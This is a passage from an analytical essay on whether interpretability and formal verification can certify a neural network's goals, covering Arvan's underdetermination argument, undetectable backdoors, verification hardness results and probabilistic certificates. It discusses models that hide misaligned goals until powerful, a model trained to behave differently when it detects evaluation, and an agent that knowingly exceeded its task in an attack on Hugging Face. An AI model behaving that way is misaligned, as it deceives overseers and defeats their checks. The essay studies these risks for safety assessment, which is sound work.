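Goodman's puzzle is about what to expect, while Kripke's is about whether any fact makes an answer right or wrong. A network's weights determine whether it answers 125 or 5, but they don't obviously determine whether 5 would be a mistake in addition or a correct answer in quaddition. Similarly, a CoinRun agent's weights determine that it will pass through the wall, but this could be a failure to stop at its goal or a success at moving right.

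### Arvan's argument about language models

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, compares two things a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. That date has passed, but we can replace it with one in 2030. The argument in the Scientific American article then runs roughly as follows:

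1. People can put a language model in an effectively unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of an effectively unlimited number of functions.
2. Researchers can observe only a tiny fraction of these situations, whether they study the model's outputs or its internal workings.
3. Whatever they observe, infinitely many harmful functions fit it as well as the safe one does.
4. So they can't reliably know that the model has learned the safe function until it misbehaves.

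The third step is right if the evidence is a finite set of tests and nothing limits the alternatives. In that case, tests alone can't logically rule out every harmful function. But the fourth step also requires that none of the functions that fit the evidence is better supported than the others.

Honesty can be probable even if there are infinitely many harmful alternatives. Suppose we give "always tells the truth" a probability of 0.9, "starts lying in 2030" 0.05, "starts lying in 2031" 0.025, and so on, halving each time. The harmful functions then have a total probability of only 0.1. We couldn't make infinitely many functions equally probable, because any positive probability, repeated infinitely, would add up to more than 1. These numbers are invented. Tests before 2030 wouldn't change them, since all the functions predict the same results until then, so the support for honesty has to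 come from something other than those tests.

We depend on such support all the time. For example, the same inspections fit both "this bridge is safe" and "this bridge is safe only until 2030". Arvan proposes keeping AI systems in line as we do people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But all the evidence so far fits both "deterrence works" and "deterrence works only until 2030", so if the argument defeats safety testing, it also defeats Arvan's proposal.

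### Simplicity and causal structure

One source of support is simplicity. "Tell the truth until 2030, then lie" contains everything in "tell the truth" and adds a condition. Goodman's invented words make it harder to say which description is simpler, but they don't change what the network needs. To switch in 2030, it must receive some information about the date and contain something that responds to it. In the same way, a device needs a clock to detect grue but not to detect green. Neander argues along similar lines that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that the frog didn't have.

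The simpler goal isn't always the one developers want, though. "Go right" is simpler than "find the coin", so an inspector who preferred simple explanations would have been right to suspect that the CoinRun agent hadn't learned to find the coin.

Simplicity is also less help with the other half of Arvan's example, the condition about gaining power. A date like 2030 is arbitrary, but a capable model with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop. The hypothesis that the model wants something else and knows we are testing it therefore needs no special clause about a date. Arvan also argues that hiding misaligned goals is the best strategy for achieving them, which is a specific and much better reason for worry than the existence of infinitely many alternatives.

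The causal structure of the network provides another kind of evidence, though Arvan treats studies of a model's inner workings as a further small sample of its behaviour. The weights determine the output for every input, so if the date is part of the input, "tell the truth" and "tell the truth until 2030" can't be equally good accounts of what the network computes. An inspector can enter a date in 2031 today. They can also look for activations that represent the date, or that represent being tested, and change them to see whether the answers change. Millière and Buckner (2024) examine what we can learn from such interventions about the internal representations of language models.

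With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are still 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can try them all, and a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described could escape every efficient test. This makes the answer hard to find, but it is no reason to think there isn't one. Arvan also worries about what a model may learn later. If its weights change after an inspection, it is no longer the network the inspector examined.

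Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence is useful, but doubt that it can identify beliefs and desires without tests of behaviour in many contexts. For example, probes are too coarse to distinguish a model that believes a statement from one that merely accepts it for a task. Belief should change with the evidence, while acceptance can also change with the practical stakes, so researchers would have to vary both and watch what the model does. The same approach could help with Arvan's example, where researchers could vary how much power a model seems to have while keeping the facts the same, and check whether it still tells the truth.

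## Can interpretability certify a network's goals?

Suppose a developer asks an inspector to certify that a drone's goal is safe before anyone flies it over a new farm. The inspector has the weights and can record the activations for any input. A certificate would have to rule out every unsafe alternative, at least to a stated degree of confidence. There is a short argument that no inspector could ever issue one:

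1. To certify a network's goal, an inspector must exclude every unsafe goal.
2. The inspector's evidence comes from the network's weights and activations.
3. Some safe goals and some unsafe goals produce the same evidence.
4. So the inspector can't exclude every unsafe goal, and no certificate is possible.

The fact that different training objectives can leave identical weights does not establish the third step, because the argument requires a similar fact about goals.

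### Identical weights are equally safe

Suppose one drone was rewarded in training for landing beside cows and another for landing on grass, and both ended up with the same weights. If we fly both over a farm where the cows are on the beach, with the same inputs, random numbers and software, they will have the same activations at every moment and land in the same place. Training objectives that produce the same weights lead to the same future behaviour under the same conditions, so the two drones are equally dangerous.

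Both might be dangerous, of course. But the inspector can find out by studying the weights they share, without knowing which reward produced them.

If training resumed on a farm with the cows on the beach, the rewards would matter again, and a certificate based on the current weights wouldn't cover the retrained drones. Someone who thinks goals depend on training history could also say that the drones already have different goals, but that difference would never affect where they land.

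*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) takes the opposite view in one part of a proof, which needs two networks that give the same output for every possible input, only one of which is aligned. Agarwal's evidence includes the CoinRun agents and the theory of mesa-objectives, but those cases involve networks that agree on training inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, an agent that runs past a misplaced coin gives different outputs from one that stops for it. Agarwal also cites work on networks that have the same outputs but different causal structures. Such networks exist, but if their outputs match on every input, they match on unfamiliar inputs too. The theorem's conditions also conflict. One requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes, and another requires it to differ between networks that compute the same function.

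The third step of the argument is therefore false if "evidence" means the complete weights and everything that follows from them, and "unsafe" means likely to cause harm. It could still be true of weaker evidence, since the inspector's tools may miss part of the network, nobody may have tried the dangerous inputs, or the difference may take too much computation to find.

### What the tools leave out

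*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor AI systems far more capable than people. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe interpretability was the only realistic route to such safeguards. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

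His reasons mostly concern the tools. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activations with errors and often miss things. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't measure how much they have missed. Inspectors learn something important if they find a mechanism for deceiving people, but proving that none exists is the hardest task, because they may have overlooked one.

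Sharkey and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with claims that a network lacks a certain kind of mechanism. One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list all of a network's features and check that none is dangerous. This works only if the list is complete and harmless features don't combine into something harmful. A formal proof would be stronger, but researchers have so far produced such proofs only for toy models, and current methods can't produce them for large ones.

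A reader who replied to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a mechanism for deception. Nanda answered that today's reconstructions might carry over things nobody understands, for example in the exact values of the activations. Another participant agreed with the reader's idea in principle, but said that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they covered.

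Amodei is more hopeful. Developers can now discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, only by trial and error. Amodei thinks looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. He also thinks interpretability could help set bounds on a model's possible errors, which would matter in areas such as finance, where a few mistakes can do great harm.

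Gaps in today's tools are a good reason not to trust a certificate issued today. Those gaps don't show that certification is impossible, and Nanda allows that AI systems might help make the necessary breakthroughs.

Some researchers argue that a certificate would be impossible without interpretability. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), alignment concerns what a model optimizes for, so nobody can fully establish it without looking inside the model. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that internal evidence can provide assurance that behavioural methods don't, and proposes trial audits of medium-sized open models. Nanda could accept much of this, because internal evidence can be necessary for a certificate without being sufficient. He wants interpretability to be one safeguard among several.

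His team has since moved in that direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he describes giving up on completely reverse-engineering models in favour of work whose value researchers can test on current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

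### Inputs that nobody has tried

Recorded activations cover only the inputs that someone has run through the network. Kabra and colleagues point out that this makes a backdoor hard to find unless the inspector already knows the trigger, which is one reason they tried to read the weights directly.

A model that behaves differently outside a test isn't hard to make. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training, with no harmful examples, to make the language model Llama-3.2-3B comply whenever a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly on such prompts, but its behaviour changed when prompts conveyed the same intention only implicitly.

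One remedy is to test more inputs, and for some networks a finite number is enough. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose outputs vary smoothly in the mathematical sense called analytic. Their result applies when the network's architecture is known and has q weights and biases. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two networks with that architecture that give exactly the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on every input.

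The cow recogniser has two weights and a bias, so almost any seven inputs would be enough. The original photographs are an exception, because cow shape and grass had the same value in all of them.

An inspector who can record activations as well as outputs needs fewer inputs to recover the weights. Sarangi and colleagues show that if no layer, including the input layer, has more than 1,000 units, 1,001 inputs are enough for nearly all settings of the weights, given some further conditions on the activation function. The inspector knows each layer's input and output, so they can solve linear equations for its weights.

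No finite set of inputs is enough for ReLU networks. Suppose a network has one input, and the inspector has tested it at 0.1 and 0.2 but nowhere in between. Someone could add three units to it that contribute

100 × [ReLU(x − 0.14) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.15) + ReLU(x − 0.16)].

This function is zero everywhere except between 0.14 and 0.16, where it rises to 1 and falls again. Even if the inspector had tested a million points, someone could make a narrower bump that fits between two of them.

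Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for these networks. If an inspector tests enough random inputs, then with high probability any network of the same design that matches the original on all of them is close to it on average. The two networks can still differ greatly on rare inputs. If their outputs differ by 1 on one input in 10,000 and match on the rest, their root-mean-square difference is only 0.01.

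The bump is easier to find in the weights, where 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 appear as biases. Weights can also reveal facts about infinitely many inputs at once. If cow shape and grass each range from 0 to 1, the recogniser's total, 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 4, must lie between −4 and 4, so its probability of "cow" lies between about 0.02 and 0.98 for every possible picture.

Another part of Agarwal's proof assumes that a fast procedure can check only finitely many inputs, so two networks could match on every input checked and differ on others. This is a sound objection to running tests, but Agarwal overlooks the possibility of using the weights to calculate a bound for all inputs together.

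### Differences that are too costly to find

Bounds are harder to calculate when a network has hidden layers. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one ReLU unit receives x, another receives −x, and the output is the sum of their activations. Each activation is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units are never active at the same time. If we consider positive and negative values of x separately, we find that the output is never more than 1.

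Every additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification method and tested it on networks designed to run on aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Such a network could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A clever method can skip most of the cases in some networks, but probably not in all of them. The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. If the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

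1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it is false. Someone can combine many such conditions into a network that outputs 1 only if all of them hold. Anyone who could always tell whether some input makes such a network output 1 could solve every puzzle of this kind. These puzzles are NP-complete, and so is the problem of verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks, as *Reluplex* showed. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

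*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes the same kind of difficulty for safety, arguing that verifying a policy is safe is coNP-complete. One harmful input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a safe policy is safe.

For some idealised systems, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can always give the right answer, however long it runs. Suppose we had a checking program that could tell whether any drone controller would ever crash its drone. We could take any other program, P, and write a controller that hovers while it runs P and crashes the drone if P finishes. The checker would then tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a general form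 of this result, Rice's theorem, to argue that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

The proof needs controllers that can run any program for an unlimited time. A real language model has a limited input length and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that either limit matters when deciding whether any input makes a given transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produce a certain output. This problem is undecidable when inputs can be any length and numbers are sufficiently precise. It becomes decidable if the input length is limited, because a program could try every input up to that length, or if each number has a fixed number of bits.

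A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. Sälzer and colleagues prove that, for transformers with fixed-width numbers, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in general, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the transformer's size. They note that their results don't rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to give an answer.

The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described are the strongest support for the third step of the argument. A clean network and a backdoored one differ in both weights and behaviour, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can identify which one has the backdoor.

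### Why a particular network may be easier

All these hardness results are about methods that must work for every network of a certain kind. A particular network can still be easy to check. If its output weights are all zero, it gives the same answer to every input, however many hidden units it has. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects many of the hardness results as evidence against general guarantees, but accepts that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. For example, *Reluplex* proved several properties of the aircraft networks despite the enormous number of possible cases.

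According to Agarwal's main theorem, no procedure for certifying that a system is aligned can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one certifies every aligned system and covers all possible inputs. A tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Known hardness results are enough to establish this for the types of network and property they cover, if, as is usually believed, no tractable procedure can solve NP-complete problems.

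But an inspector doesn't have to certify every safe system. A building inspector can reject a sound design because nobody knows how to analyse it. Agarwal accepts that certificates become possible again if the inspector may reject some safe systems, or if the certificate covers only a limited range of inputs.

If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient inspection that never passes a backdoored network must also reject almost all clean networks from the same source. If it often passed the clean ones, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which no efficient test can do when the backdoor is undetectable. Developers of clean networks would have to provide something more, such as a record of training that others can replay, or build a different kind of network.

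Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the kinds of problem that verification programs now attempt in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one set, the programs must determine whether changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture can alter the answer of an image classifier with 138 million weights. In another, they must determine whether changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value can alter the answers of two small transformers that classify pictures. These transformers have only two and three layers, to make verification easier, and they classify about 60% and 62% of ordinary pictures correctly.

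A proof of this kind is very different from a certificate for a goal. Even if an inspector proves that no small change to a picture of a cow on grass will alter the network's answer, the network might still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Another set of competition problems, in which a neural network controls a drone with four rotors, comes closer to certifying what a system will bring about. The researchers trained the controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the drone, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the drone reaches its target, the drone must settle there. Verifiers try to prove that the number falls in this way from every starting point in a region. A proof would show that the drone reaches its target from anywhere in the region, however we describe the network's goal. But these problems use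 a second, small network to approximate the physics of flight, so the proof would apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

Training a controller along with the means to check it is one way to avoid the worst cases. As a more general approach, Melo and colleagues argue that developers could build aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, even though nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. The difficulty is ensuring that safe parts remain safe when combined. A program that finds a user's files and a program that encrypts files can both be harmless, but together they could lock people out of their own computers.

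Yao argues that safe policies would be almost impossible to find because they have measure zero among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But training doesn't pick at random. Units with exactly equal weights for cows and grass also have measure zero among all possible units, yet training on the original photographs produces one every time the weights start at zero.

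### Certificates for behaviour

Contrary to the first step of the argument, an inspector doesn't have to exclude every unsafe goal if the certificate concerns what the system can do. Suppose a developer adds a simple program that replaces any command that would take the drone outside the farm. If the inspector can prove that this program works and that the drone follows the replacement commands, the drone will stay on the farm whether its network is pursuing cows, grass or something no one has thought of.

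Such a certificate covers only the harms that someone has defined. The edge of a farm is easy to define, but manipulation of a user is much harder. Agarwal emphasises that there is no agreed formal definition of alignment, so a claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no clear meaning. Großmann adds that human values differ between people, change over time, and may change because of AI. These problems don't prevent a certificate that a drone will stay inside a fence, but they are serious obstacles to certifying good behaviour in general, and reading the weights wouldn't remove them.

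The proof must also describe the program that actually runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that if an output falls very close to a limit, a different version of the software may put it on the other side. The competition therefore fixed the software version and put violations within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. Verifiers can also have bugs. To discourage wrong answers, the competition gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

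A certificate for one system may not cover a group of systems. Großmann notes that in the attack on Hugging Face, one AI agent recognised that it was going beyond its intended task, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Messages from other agents are inputs, so a proof about every possible input would cover them, but a certificate based on conversations with a single user would not.

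### Certificates that give probabilities

Most safety decisions accept some risk, so an inspector might instead certify that a drone's goal is probably safe. Suppose that, from what is known about training, there is a 90% chance that it has a safe goal and a 10% chance that it has an unsafe one. The drone passes an inspection that 95% of drones with safe goals pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that its goal is safe is now

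0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × u),

where u is the proportion of drones with unsafe goals that also pass. If u is 0.2, the answer is 0.977, so the inspection has reduced the probability of an unsafe goal from 10% to 2.3%. If u is 0.95, the evidence is equally likely under both goals and the answer stays at 0.9, however often the inspector repeats the inspection.

An inspection may detect some unsafe goals but not others. Suppose the 10% chance of an unsafe goal is made up of an 8% chance of one the inspection always detects and a 2% chance of one it never detects, and that drones with safe goals always pass. After a pass, the probability of a safe goal is 0.9/0.92, or 0.978. A better inspection of the first group couldn't raise this, because the inspection already detects all of them. To reach 99.9%, the starting probability of an undetectable unsafe goal would have to be below about 0.1%.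 The inspector would need evidence from outside the inspection to justify that figure, for example that the training farms had often separated cows from grass.

Different kinds of evidence can complement each other. If a behavioural test misses 10% of unsafe models and a probe misses 30%, only 3% will escape both if their failures are independent. But if the probe misses every model that the test misses, 10% will still escape both. Nanda's case for combining methods therefore depends on the methods failing in different ways.

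An inspector can also estimate how often a system will fail without determining its goal. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. Yao argues for a limit of one failure in a billion for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Supporting that with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises them. Internal evidence about whether a model recognises tests could help check the second assumption.

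### What each claim would need

Certifying how a network was trained is different from certifying how it will behave, and can be easier. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared models trained by DPO with identical settings on two objectives, which differed in the preference the researchers had reversed in the data. Training changed only small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. The main direction in which these weights varied separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with the length of training (−0.056). But the two objectives conflicted on the training data, so this result doesn't extend to objectives that never conflict in training.

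The table sets out what an inspector would need for four claims about the drone.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It was trained with a reward for landing beside cows | Reference networks trained with this reward and with every plausible alternative, and a measurement that separates them | If two rewards led to the same updates, only training records can separate them |
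| It has a representation of cows | A probe that still works when cows and grass appear separately, and interventions showing that the network uses the information | The probe may detect something that usually accompanies cows |
| It will stay on the farm under stated conditions | A precise definition of the conditions and the boundary, and a proof that covers every input they allow | The proof may be too costly, or its model of the drone may be wrong |
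| It pursues cows in all situations | An agreed definition of a goal, a proof or strong evidence about its choices on every possible input, and a guarantee that its weights won't change | Finite tests leave alternatives open, and no known method can provide such a proof for a large network |
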